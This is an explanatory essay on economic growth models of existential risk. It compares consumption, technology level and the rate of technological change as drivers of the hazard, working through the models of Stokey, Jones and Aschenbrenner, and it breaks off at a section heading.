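# Consumption or technology as the driver of existential risk in economic growth models

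## Hazard rates, survival, and three things that could drive the risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Philosophers have written about the prospect for decades, and more recently a few economists have added it to models of economic growth. In several of these models, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises as the world grows richer and then falls towards zero. Economists call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

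The forecast depends on where the danger comes from. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, the best-known early model of this kind, risk rises with consumption (the goods and services people use) and falls with spending on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that the gravest hazards, such as engineered pathogens and AI systems with the wrong goals, come from new technology. If risk comes from technology rather than consumption, it is unclear whether getting richer still makes humanity safer.

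### From hazard to survival

The hazard rate, written δ (delta), is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on the pace of AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year. The chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the later months only matter if the world has survived the earlier ones.

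Carry the sum on over all future time and the result is cumulative risk, the area under the hazard rate. The survival probability follows from it:

S = exp(−∫δ dt)

The probability of survival, S, is above zero only if the area under the hazard curve is finite, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth*, so a hazard rate that settles at any positive level makes catastrophe certain eventually. "Survival" here means that no man-made catastrophe ever happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out the risk of natural extinction, which is much smaller. They cite an estimate that puts it below one in 870,000 a year.

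The three paths considered here all start at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which would amount to a little under 10% a century if it stayed constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this rate for the present day, taking it from Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on the economics of climate change. The figure is assumed rather than measured, but it is a useful round number.

On the first path, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year forever. On another, it falls exponentially by 1% a year, so the total hazard over all time is 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1 and the probability of survival is e^(−0.1), about 90%. On the remaining path, the hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to time. It equals 0.1% ÷ (1 + t/100), with t in years, so it starts at 0.1% and initially falls at the same rate as the exponential path. It halves after a century and reaches a tenth of its initial value after 900 years.

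| Chance of having survived after | Constant hazard | Falling 1% a year | Falling like 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 90% | 79% |
| 10,000 years | under 0.01% | 90% | 63% |
| 1 million years | effectively zero | 90% | 40% |
| All future time | zero | 90% | zero |

In the 1/t column, the hazard falls towards zero, but the chance of surviving forever is still zero because the fall keeps slowing down. Cumulative risk rises by 0.069 between years 100 and 300, by the same amount between years 300 and 700, and again between years 700 and 1,500. Each period is twice as long as the one before and about half as dangerous per year, so each adds the same amount, and cumulative risk grows without limit. A hazard that falls like a power of time leaves a chance of permanent survival only if the power is greater than 1, as with 1/t².

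After a century the two falling paths differ by about one percentage point. Even perfect measurements of the declining risk over those hundred years would hardly show which path the world was on, so the forecast has to come from a theory of why risk falls. The same problem arises over a shorter horizon in Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026), where estimates of the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years range from about 1% to about 49%. Nearly all of that spread comes from the assumed shape of the hazard curve.

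### Three candidate drivers

A driver is the quantity that the hazard formula makes responsible for raising risk. The literature offers three.

Consumption drives the risk when consuming more does more damage. Burning petrol and heating homes with gas add carbon dioxide to the air, so the risk of extreme climate change rises as people drive more and use more heating.

The level of technology drives the risk when the danger comes from what people already know how to do. Once physicists had worked out how to build a nuclear bomb, that knowledge remained even when nobody was inventing anything new. Knowledge can also protect, so a higher level of technology may raise or lower the risk. In the slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner paired viruses with vaccines, and the making of nuclear weapons with the means of deterring their use.

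The rate of technological change drives the risk when the danger lies in trying something new. The first people to take an experimental drug run a risk that later patients do not, and that risk ends with the trial. The slides give the examples of a virology laboratory at the frontier and building an AI whose effects nobody knows in advance.

Economic growth usually moves consumption, the level of technology and its rate of change together, so they are easy to confuse, but some shocks affect them differently. If everybody consumed a tenth less from tomorrow while research continued as before, the hazard would fall at once if consumption drives it. If either the level of technology or its rate of change drives the hazard, the cut would have no effect unless somebody spent the savings on safeguards. If instead all research stopped, a hazard driven by the rate of change would drop to zero. A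 hazard driven by the level would stay constant from that day, making survival forever impossible.

This last contrast is between state risks and transition risks, which some writers call step risks. A state risk continues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, while a transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology and ends when that step is over. *State vs. step risk* (2024), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with some earlier mentions. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. Without any means of deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Gan compares the two kinds of risk to the hazards of a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so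 is each stretch climbed. Climbing more slowly increases the number of days on the mountain but not the number of stretches.

Transition risk and state risk differ in how timing affects survival. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, treats a transition risk as a single drop in the survival curve. A step that carries a 10% chance of catastrophe cuts the probability of survival by a tenth whether the world takes it next year or in 2150, provided that waiting does not change the odds and the step does not affect the later hazard. State risk keeps accumulating while the world waits. Sandberg therefore recommends reducing state risks as early as possible and putting off some transitions indefinitely. The exception is a risky transition that lowers state risk, which is better made early if haste does not make it more dangerous.

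A real hazard can involve both transition risk and state risk. In Gan's model of an AI laboratory, training a stronger system brings transition risk, and running the current one brings state risk every month it is in use. The wiki entry suggests that natural risks are mostly state risks and man-made ones mostly transition risks. That seems too simple, because nuclear arsenals are man-made and have threatened the world for as long as they have existed.

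### How fast extra consumption loses its value

None of this explains yet why anyone would expect wealth to bring safety. The expectation rests on a familiar fact about money, that an extra thousand pounds matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists measure how quickly the benefit shrinks with a number, γ (gamma). In the usual formula the utility, or wellbeing, from consumption C is

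u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ)

with the logarithm of C taking its place when γ is exactly 1. The unit is chosen so that C = 1 is a life no better than death, with a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ−1). At γ = 1.5, the value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, the ceiling is 2. Somebody at C = 4 has a utility of 1, at C = 16 it is 1.5, and at C = 100 it is 1.8. Becoming six times richer, from 16 to 100, adds only 0.3, while death would take away everything.

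Now let this person face a 1% chance of dying and losing the year's utility, and ask what share of the year's consumption would be worth giving up to be rid of it. The formula gives these answers:

| Consumption level | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 15.8% |

At every γ the rich give up a larger share of their consumption for safety than the poor do, but the size of the effect depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.5 the share never gets past 2%, however rich the person becomes. At γ = 1.5 it is already near 16% at a consumption level of 100, and it keeps climbing. This is the wealth effect, which arises because richer people value extra consumption less and survival more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, "Safety is a luxury", using the economist's term for a good that takes up a growing share of the budget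 as income rises.

Growth models replace the person with a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who divides the world's resources between consumption and safety. The planner stands to lose the whole discounted future, rather than the single year at stake in the example. The same logic applies, but only if the loss is total. If a disaster would instead cut everyone's consumption by, say, a third, then under the same formula the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid it is the same at every level of wealth.

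The strength of the effect determines the shape of the hazard path. The three paths in the first table come from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Under the planner's choices, the hazard falls exponentially if γ is above 1, falls as 1/t if γ is exactly 1, and levels off at a positive constant if γ is below 1. Humanity can survive forever only if γ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same threshold when they ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth from advanced AI. If γ is above 1, the planner accepts very little, however fast the growth. If γ is 1 or below, the planner accepts much more, and the amount depends on how much growth AI offers.

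Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies in support of a γ above 1, and they describe 1.5 as a central estimate in macroeconomics. But economists can only estimate γ from choices made at incomes people have had so far. The forecast depends on γ staying above 1 at far higher incomes, and there is no evidence about that either way.

### The time of perils

The idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period is older than the models. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and quickly acquiring the means to destroy themselves. Some limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the others perish. Sagan's phrase is still used. The British philosopher Derek Parfit had already described in 1984 what such a view implies for people who care about the far future, and he later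 discussed a related idea, the "hinge of history", an especially influential time. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the present era the precipice. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he dates its beginning to the atomic bomb and describes it as "a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey", in which power has grown exponentially without a matching growth in wisdom.

Thorstad formulated the idea as a hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for several centuries but drop to a low level if humanity survives them. Simple arithmetic shows why so many people want this to be true. Ord puts the risk for the coming century at one in six. If every later century were as bad, the chance of lasting another thousand years would be about 16%, and of lasting ten thousand about one in 80 million. Anyone who thinks the risk is high today and still hopes for a long future has to believe that it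 will fall a long way, but that hope is not evidence that it will.

People usually think existential risk is high because recent technology is so destructive. Thorstad observes that future technology will probably surpass today's, which taken alone suggests that risk will rise. A forecast of falling risk therefore needs a mechanism that lowers the hazard rate by more than new inventions raise it.

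Sagan and Ord look to wisdom to lower the risk. Thorstad finds this proposal short on detail and tests it on unity, one of the virtues Ord hopes humanity will acquire. If a country with 5% of the world's people merged into a world government, the population it answers for would grow twentyfold, so the importance it attaches to human survival would rise at most twentyfold. The hypothesis requires a change orders of magnitude larger. For China and India, which each hold more than 15% of the world's people, the rise would be less than sevenfold. Another proposal, settling other planets, would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk.

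The wealth effect is a more definite mechanism, and Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's use of it is probably the best argument yet made for the time of perils. It explains why people would want more safety as they grow richer, and the parameter γ measures how much more. But wanting safety doesn't lower the hazard unless the consumption people give up actually reduces the risk. If consumption causes the risk, consuming less is already a remedy. If the danger is a published method for making a virus, consuming less helps only if the money saved pays for vaccines, surveillance or controls that work. Economists first worked out the wealth effect for pollution, where the harm comes directly from production and consumption, and a society rich enough to care about smoke can pay for cleaner chimneys.

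## Before 2019: pollution, the value of life, and dangerous inventions

In the early 1990s economists noticed that some kinds of pollution rise and then fall as countries grow richer, a pattern they named the environmental Kuznets curve. Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, showed that a planner's choices alone could produce this curve in a model where ordinary output causes the harm. Aschenbrenner later called this model the most relevant earlier work on growth and the environment. The idea that new inventions are themselves the danger entered growth theory separately, through research on what people will pay to stay alive.

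### Stokey's model of dirty output

The model starts from potential output, F, which is what an economy would produce with its dirtiest and cheapest methods. Cleaner methods produce less. Suppose the planner chooses methods that yield a fraction z of potential output. Leaving investment aside, and following the version that Brock and Taylor (2004) give in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, consumption and pollution are

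C = F × z

E = F × z^m, with m greater than 1

If m is 3, giving up a tenth of output cuts pollution by 27%, and giving up half cuts it by 87.5%. Each further cut in pollution requires giving up more output than the last, and eliminating pollution would mean producing nothing.

The planner chooses z by weighing the gains from slightly dirtier methods against the losses. Raising z by 1% gives people 1% more to consume, and the gain is proportional to C × u′(C), where u′(C) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Under the usual utility formula, this equals C^(1−γ). Pollution, E, rises by m%. If each unit of pollution does a fixed amount of harm, B, the added harm is proportional to m × B × E.

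A poor economy pollutes little and badly needs more goods, so the gain exceeds the damage even at z = 1. The planner would use still dirtier methods if there were any. Nobody spends anything on cleaning, and pollution grows exactly as fast as output. But the damage grows in step with output and the gain doesn't, so at some level of output the two are equal. This is the turning point, where cleaner methods first become worth their price. Beyond it the planner keeps the gain and the damage equal, which means that

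E = C^(1−γ) ÷ (m × B)

After the turning point, whether pollution rises or falls depends only on γ. If γ is above 1, pollution falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, pollution stays constant, and if γ is below 1, it keeps rising, though more slowly than consumption. The table shows this for m = 3, with output and pollution as multiples of their values at the turning point.

| Potential output | Pollution, γ = 0.5 | Pollution, γ = 1 | Pollution, γ = 1.5 | Share of output given up, γ = 1.5 |
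|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.67 | 45% |
| 16 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.45 | 70% |
| 64 | 5.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 83% |

People in the bottom row are still better off than people at the turning point. With γ at 1.5, they consume about eleven times as much. But five-sixths of potential output now goes to controlling pollution, and that share approaches 100% as growth continues. Using the parameter values with which Stokey reproduced the Kuznets curve, Brock and Taylor calculated that pollution control would slow the growth of income per person from 4% a year to about 1.6%.

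### How well the curve has held up

Air pollution in the United States fell at a much lower cost than that. Brock and Taylor plotted American emissions from 1940 to 1998. Total emissions of most regulated air pollutants rose and then fell. Nitrogen oxides were the exception, perhaps because they were only reaching their peak at the end of the period. Emissions per dollar of output dropped by about 98% for particulates and 88% for sulphur dioxide, while the economy grew more than eightfold. Pollution control cost at most 1% to 2% of GDP. Business spending on it rose quickly in the 1970s and then levelled off as a share of the economy.

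This is a problem for any theory in which ever greater sacrifices bring pollution down. Brock and Taylor, in *The Green Solow model* (2010), argue that better cleaning technology caused most of the decline. In their alternative model, a young economy at first grows faster than its cleaning technology improves, so pollution rises. Once growth slows to its long-run pace, the technology improves faster than the economy grows, and pollution falls. The share of output spent on cleaning never changes, and nobody has to care more about the environment than before. A rise and fall in pollution is therefore poor evidence for the wealth effect, because a model without a wealth effect produces the same curve.

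Brock and Taylor describe a study by Hilton and Levinson of lead in petrol in 48 countries between 1972 and 1992. Richer countries burned more petrol but put less lead in each gallon, so total lead emissions rose and then fell with income. The fall appeared only in the data from after 1983, when the damage to health had become well known. Wealth seems to have reduced emissions through policy, and only once people knew the danger.

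The evidence is weaker for other pollutants. The environmental economist David Stern (2004) wrote that newer evidence suggested emissions keep rising with income, and that nobody had tested the theoretical models empirically. Rohrbacher's (2012) master's thesis, *The Environmental Kuznets Curve in Consideration of Learning by Doing in Abatement*, surveys the field and found the curve mainly for local, short-lived pollutants, while long-lived global ones tended to keep rising. A model in *The EKC and Flow versus Stock Pollution* shows how the two trends could be connected. As a long-lived pollutant accumulates, society cuts the short-lived one more and more to keep the total damage tolerable, so the fall in short-lived pollution is partly a response to the buildup of the long-lived kind.

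Existential risks are more like long-lived global pollutants than city smog. A town that cleans its air benefits within a few years, whereas a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe shares the benefit with everyone, including people not yet born. The pollution record gives the least support to falling risk in the cases most like extinction.

### What a year of life is worth

In Stokey's model, pollution makes life worse without ending it. People subtract its harm from the pleasure of consumption, so only the pleasure added by an extra unit of consumption matters. When the harm is death, people lose all their utility, so the size of the loss depends on how good life already is.

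Robert Hall and Charles Jones built a model around this point to explain why rich countries spend so much on medicine. In the simplest version in Hall and Jones (2007), *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, lifetime utility is the number of years a person expects to live multiplied by the utility of each year. Income can go on consumption, which improves every year, or on health, which adds years. To value a year of life in goods, divide its utility by the utility of one more unit of consumption. With the usual utility formula, the value of a year as a multiple of annual consumption is

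(C^(γ−1) − 1) ÷ (γ − 1)

This multiple drives the wealth effect. At γ = 1.5, it rises from two at C = 4 to eighteen at C = 100. In the long run, the value of a year of life grows γ times as fast as consumption, so it grows faster than income whenever γ is above 1.

A rising value of life isn't enough by itself to make health spending rise as a share of income, because the money also has to buy extra years. Hall and Jones explain that the outcome depends on how quickly the returns to consumption diminish compared with the returns to medicine. If it were technically impossible to live past 100, they note, spending would stop rising at that point however rich people became. They estimate that a 1% increase in health inputs improves health, measured as the inverse of the death rate, by 0.25% to 0.40% for the very young and the middle-aged, but by only about 0.04% for the oldest group. These estimates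 assume that medical technology and spending together account for two-thirds of the long fall in mortality.

On those figures, the value of life rises fast enough to increase the optimal share of spending that goes to health. The American health share rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and Hall and Jones projected that the optimal share would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century. This is a projection of what a planner ought to spend, and American medicine is expensive for many other reasons. But the share has risen in nearly every advanced country, under very different systems of insurance and public provision, which makes a common cause such as income more plausible.

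### Research as Russian roulette

Jones then considered what happens if economic growth itself can kill people. Jones (2010), an early draft of *Life and Growth*, begins with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If a large part of the world had died in that war, the inventions of the previous thirty years would seem to have done more harm than good. The draft then turns to weaponised anthrax, laboratory-enhanced viruses, self-replicating machines and accidents at particle colliders. It appeared nearly nine years before the first draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, so growth theorists modelled dangerous technology well before they modelled consumption as a driver of existential risk.

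The simplest version is in the April 2013 draft. Each generation decides whether to do research. With a small probability π (pi) the research causes a disaster that kills everyone in that generation, and otherwise it raises consumption by a fraction g. Without research, consumption stays where it is and nobody is in danger. The expected gain from trying is roughly (1 − π) × g × C × u′(C), the utility of the extra consumption multiplied by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. The expected loss is π × u(C). Research is worthwhile as long as

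g > [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [u(C) ÷ (C × u′(C))]

The last term is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, the quantity that Hall and Jones had studied (a generation here lives for one period). Because g and π are constant, whether research stays worth the risk depends on whether this multiple keeps growing. When γ is below 1, the multiple levels off, and if research is worth the risk for a rich generation, it remains so for every later one. When γ is 1 or more, the multiple grows without limit, and research eventually stops being worth the risk.

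Suppose each round of research raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, and the economy starts at C = 4. The figures below use the exact comparison of utilities rather than the approximation above, and assume that a disaster ends humanity. This is one of two readings Jones gave the 2010 version. In the other, a dangerous product such as asbestos kills a small, predictable share of the population.

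| γ | Consumption at which research stops | Rounds played | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 31 | 22 | 80% |
| 1 | about 12,500 | 85 | 43% |
| 0.5 | never | no limit | zero |

Only societies that stop research have any chance of lasting, and those with a higher γ stop sooner. In the bottom row, the economy grows exponentially until the disaster arrives, and the planner accepts this because the risk is worth taking by each generation's own standards. The middle row also differs from the pollution case, since at γ = 1 Stokey's planner lets pollution stay constant forever, while Jones's planner eventually stops all research. Even at γ = 1, the loss from death keeps growing as life improves, whereas the harm from a unit of pollution is fixed.

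In the 2010 version, society can also choose how fast to grow. Jones compares this to driving "slowly and safely, or fast and recklessly". Faster growth raises the death rate, so the best growth rate declines gradually as people get richer and reaches zero at a finite level of consumption.

Stopping research works so well in these models because all the danger comes from making new inventions (transition risk) and none persists from earlier ones (state risk). The basic model also assumes that research can't make anyone safer, for example by producing a vaccine, and that the planner can halt it everywhere. Because no cleaner method is available, the only way to reduce the danger is to do less research.

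### Ideas that save lives

Jones thought it a serious limitation that research in the roulette model could only endanger people, because technology has arguably saved more lives than it has cost. The richer model in the 2013 draft therefore has two kinds of ideas, one for making consumption goods and one for life-saving goods such as drugs, seatbelts and pollution scrubbers. The planner divides scientists and workers between them. The death rate depends only on h, the amount of life-saving goods per person:

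δ = h^(−β)

Here δ is an individual's yearly risk of death, not the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. β measures how well safety goods work, as it does in Aschenbrenner's later hazard formula.

The split of scientists and workers between the two sectors again depends on two opposing effects. As life-saving goods multiply, the death rate falls, leaving fewer deaths to prevent. Meanwhile, each life becomes worth more relative to consumption. If both sectors grow at the same rate, the first effect lowers the return to safety at a pace proportional to β, and the second raises it at a pace proportional to γ − 1. When γ is greater than 1 + β, the second effect is larger, so scientists and workers move steadily into the life-saving sector and the fraction left in the consumption sector approaches zero.

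Consumption still grows, because the population grows and even a shrinking fraction of it can add new ideas. But it grows more slowly than it could. For γ between 1.5 and 2 and β between 0.10 and 0.25, Jones estimated that consumption's long-run growth rate is between 33% and 79% of the feasible rate, with an average of 56% across cases. GDP doesn't slow down, since life-saving goods count towards it too. When γ is less than 1 + β, people move into the consumption sector instead, and the death rate still falls towards zero, but more slowly.

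The γ needed for a shift towards safety depends on β. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted American death rates fell by 1.2% a year while real health spending rose by 4.1% a year. The ratio gives a β of about 0.29, which is probably an overestimate because it credits medicine with the whole improvement. With that β, the shift needs a γ above roughly 1.3. Jones cites studies of how the value of life changes over time, which find that it rises about twice as fast as income. This would put γ near 2. A review of many studies found that the value of life rises more slowly than income, which would put γ below 1, too low for the shift.

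Research and spending have shifted toward health, which fits the case where safety takes priority over consumption. Health accounted for about 7% of American research and development spending in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. In a group of eight rich countries, including the United States, the share rose from around 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs made up about 4% of American patents in 1963 and more than 13% in 1999. Health spending per person grew by 4.67% a year between 1950 and 2009, compared with 1.84% for other consumption.

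These numbers show that people buy more medicine as they get richer, but not that they will buy protection against extinction. Jones warned that the health sector only roughly matches the model's life-saving sector, since it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer highways. A patient who pays for a heart operation also gets the whole benefit, whereas protection against extinction benefits everyone. Jones set aside whether markets would provide enough safety, but said the problem could be particularly important for existential risks.

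### Stop research or redirect it

The two models in *Life and Growth* imply different choices for a society rich enough to worry about the risk of death. In the roulette model, it should give up research, and consumption never rises again. In the other, it should move researchers from consumer goods to safety and keep growing. Jones attributed the difference to the death rate, which depends on how fast the economy grows in the roulette model and on the level of technology in the other. If growth itself causes the deaths, only ending growth can reduce the risk to zero. Jones argued that adding a second, life-saving technology to the roulette model probably wouldn't change this, as long as growth still carried its own risk of death.

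A society following Stokey's planner would also keep growing, while spending more and more on cleanup. If γ is above 1, growth in that model helps anyone worried about pollution, because it brings closer the point where pollution starts to fall. In the roulette model, the same value of γ is the reason to stop growing, so a high regard for safety can be a reason for or against growth, depending on what causes the harm.

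It is hard to tell from history which model is closer to the truth. Research has not wound down anywhere, but the roulette model allows for that if the chance of disaster per idea is very small, or if γ is below 1. Continued research is also what one would expect if nobody can stop it. In a summary of this work for the *NBER Reporter*, Jones (2013) estimated that concern for life could cut consumption growth by 20% to 60%, or stop it entirely, and left it to later research to decide between these possibilities.

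The published version of *Life and Growth* appeared in 2016, and Jones returned to the subject in a 2024 paper on AI. In the model with two kinds of ideas, consumption slowed the spread of safety only by competing for scientists and workers. Aschenbrenner took up this model and made consumption a source of danger as well.

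## Aschenbrenner's model, 2019–2020: consumption raises risk and safety spending lowers it

Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) changed Jones's model by replacing the risk of one person's death with the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity, and by making consumption one of its causes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reused the title for a 2024 paper.

### Two sectors and a hazard formula

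The economy has a consumption sector and a safety sector. Safety goods include pollution control, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and laboratory equipment that keeps engineered germs from escaping. Each sector has workers, who make the goods, and scientists, who add to that sector's own stock of ideas. With A for the stock of consumption ideas and B for the stock of safety ideas, total output in the two sectors is

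C = A^α × workers in consumption

H = B^α × workers in safety

More ideas make each worker in the sector more productive. In either sector, the number of new ideas each year is (scientists)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ. Here λ is at most 1, so doubling the scientists at most doubles the new ideas. φ is below 1, which means that each further percentage increase in the stock of ideas takes more research than the last. Steady growth in output per person therefore needs an ever larger number of scientists, and in the long run only a growing population can supply them. If the population grows at a rate n, output per person eventually grows at k × n, where

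k = αλ ÷ (1 − φ)

When k is 1, population growth of 1% a year eventually produces 1% annual growth in output per person. With a lower k, research raises output per person less.

Both sectors enter the hazard rate:

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard, ε measures how strongly consumption raises it, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, so doubling consumption raises the hazard by 32%, doubling safety goods lowers it by 19%, and doubling both raises it by 7%. The scale effect, ε − β, determines whether a larger economy with the same ratio of consumption to safety goods is more or less dangerous.

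Consumption technology, A, does not appear in the hazard formula and affects risk only by making workers more productive. Suppose that α is 1, that 95% of workers make consumption goods, and that discoveries double A overnight. If nobody changes jobs, consumption (C) doubles and the hazard rises by 32%. If half of the consumption workers move to the safety sector instead, C stays the same, safety output (H) rises more than tenfold, and the hazard halves. The same discoveries can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how people use the extra productivity.

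### Why total consumption

Aschenbrenner argues that without the technology behind modern consumption, nobody would have to fear catastrophic climate change, dangerous AI or nuclear war. He adds that higher consumption may mean more carbon emissions, more powerful AI and more hazardous biotechnology. He uses totals where Jones used amounts per person, because the "risk of catastrophic climate change depends on total emissions, not per-capita emissions". He makes the same point about dangerous biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

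These examples support using totals rather than averages, because a seatbelt protects one passenger, while a pandemic can start from a single laboratory regardless of the world's population. They give weaker support to the claim that consumption drives risk. Carbon emissions do come from what people consume, but a country can build warheads or stock a virus collection without its citizens consuming more. Aschenbrenner offers no separate evidence that those dangers grow with consumption.

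The economist Matt Clancy explains the assumption differently in New Things Under the Sun's *When technology goes bad*. He argues that larger economies are more dangerous because they tend to have more advanced technology and more people, any one of whom might misuse a terrible weapon. Consumption would then be a proxy for technology and population, which usually grow along with it. The proxy stops working well when people restrain their consumption for the sake of safety, because this lowers the hazard in the formula even if the dangerous knowledge and the people who might misuse it are still there.

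The model also treats every catastrophe as a permanent fall to zero utility. This fits extinction exactly and roughly fits a war that sends the survivors back to the Stone Age. Aschenbrenner notes that the model excludes an irreversible spread of authoritarian rule, because people would still be alive and might find life worth living.

### When the safety share never changes

Take a society that always puts the same fraction of its workers and scientists into safety. Consumption and safety goods then grow at the same rate, g + n, where g is growth per person and n is population growth. The hazard grows at

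(ε − β) × (g + n)

If ε is below β, the hazard falls exponentially without anybody becoming more careful. If the two are equal, the hazard stays constant, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Some earlier economic work on catastrophes, including papers by Martin and Pindyck, assumed that society could avert each danger by giving up a constant share of consumption. In Aschenbrenner's terms, that amounts to assuming that ε equals β.

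If ε is greater than β, the hazard grows without limit. With the simulation's values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, and with population and output per person each growing by 1% a year, the hazard grows by 0.2% a year and doubles about every 350 years. If it were 0.1% a year today, humanity would have about a 4% chance of surviving another thousand years, compared with 37% if the hazard stayed constant.

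### When the planner can move people into safety

The planner can respond to the growing danger by changing the split of workers and scientists between consumption and safety, and by changing how many people are scientists. The planner discounts future utility, by 2% a year in the simulation.

Let V be what survival is worth to people, measured in years of current consumption. V covers the whole discounted future, so it is much larger than the value of a single year of life. The hazard costs people δ × V a year on average. At the planner's best split,

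workers in safety ÷ workers in consumption = βδV ÷ (1 − εδV)

The top of the fraction is the benefit of 1% more safety goods, and the bottom is the benefit of 1% more consumption minus the harm from the higher hazard. At a hazard of 0.1%, the planner puts 6% of workers into safety when V is 200 years' consumption, 33% when it is 1,000 years and 75% when it is 2,000 years. At 2,500 years the bottom would be zero, because extra consumption would do as much harm through risk as it does good, and the planner never lets the economy reach that point.

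This limit produces the long-run fall in risk. When γ is above 1, V keeps growing as people get richer, at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person. But δ × V can't go above 1/ε, which is 2.5 in the simulation. In the long run it settles just under that limit, so the hazard has to fall as fast as V rises:

rate at which the hazard falls = (γ − 1) × growth of consumption per person

When γ is 1 or less and ε is above β, permanent survival is impossible. The 2024 model has the same threshold for γ but a different hazard formula.

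| | Fixed shares | Planner, γ of 1 or less | Planner, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls exponentially | Hazard falls exponentially | Hazard falls exponentially |
| ε moderately above β | Hazard grows without limit | No permanent survival | Hazard falls exponentially |
| ε far above β | Hazard grows without limit | No permanent survival | No permanent survival |

An existential risk Kuznets curve can therefore appear only in the middle row. In the top row, the economy can become safer without changing its priorities.

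The long-run fall is slow. Consumption per person ends up growing at

k × n × [β − (ε − β)/k] ÷ (γ + ε − 1)

In an illustrative case with k = 1, γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, β = 0.3 and population growth of 1%, the economy could raise consumption per person by 1% a year. The planner chooses growth of about 0.22% and puts the rest of the potential growth into safety. The hazard falls at half that rate, about 0.11% a year, and takes roughly 620 years to halve, during which consumption per person quadruples.

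The result is sensitive to k. Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for k from the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer, and the parameters in his simulation imply a value of 1.8. The last column below shows the chance of permanent survival if the hazard were 0.1% today and the long-run decline started immediately.

| k | Consumption growth the economy could reach | Growth the planner chooses | Time for the hazard to halve | Chance of permanent survival |
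|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.06% | 2,500 years | 3% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.22% | 620 years | 41% |
| 1.8 | 1.8% | 0.49% | 280 years | 66% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.56% | 250 years | 70% |

In all four rows, humanity has some chance of surviving forever. At the low end of the range, that chance is about one in thirty.

### When safety can't keep up

Even a planner who puts nearly everybody into safety can fail. Safety goods per person can grow no faster than k × n in the long run, which pushes the hazard down at a rate of β × k × n. Population growth pushes it up at (ε − β) × n, since total consumption and total safety goods both grow with the number of people. The upward push wins if

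(ε − β) ÷ β is greater than k

With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the left side is 1/3, so research would have to be very unproductive for this to happen. With ε = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the left side is 2, the top of the range for k. Aschenbrenner compares this regime to the doomsday argument and to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilisations. Society could hold the hazard down by letting consumption shrink exponentially, but life would eventually become worse than death.

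Aschenbrenner concludes that catastrophe is inevitable in this regime whatever society does. He argues that halting population growth would bring only temporary relief, because safety technology would stop growing too. This claim is stronger than the model's equation for new ideas supports. In that equation, a constant number of scientists keeps adding ideas forever, though the percentage growth rate shrinks. If population and consumption both stopped growing while safety research went on, the hazard would fall as a power of time. The exponent is 1.8 with the simulation's values for research and β, and any exponent above 1 leaves a chance of permanent survival. Catastrophe is therefore inevitable in this regime only if the population keeps growing.

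### How Aschenbrenner decides that ε is above β

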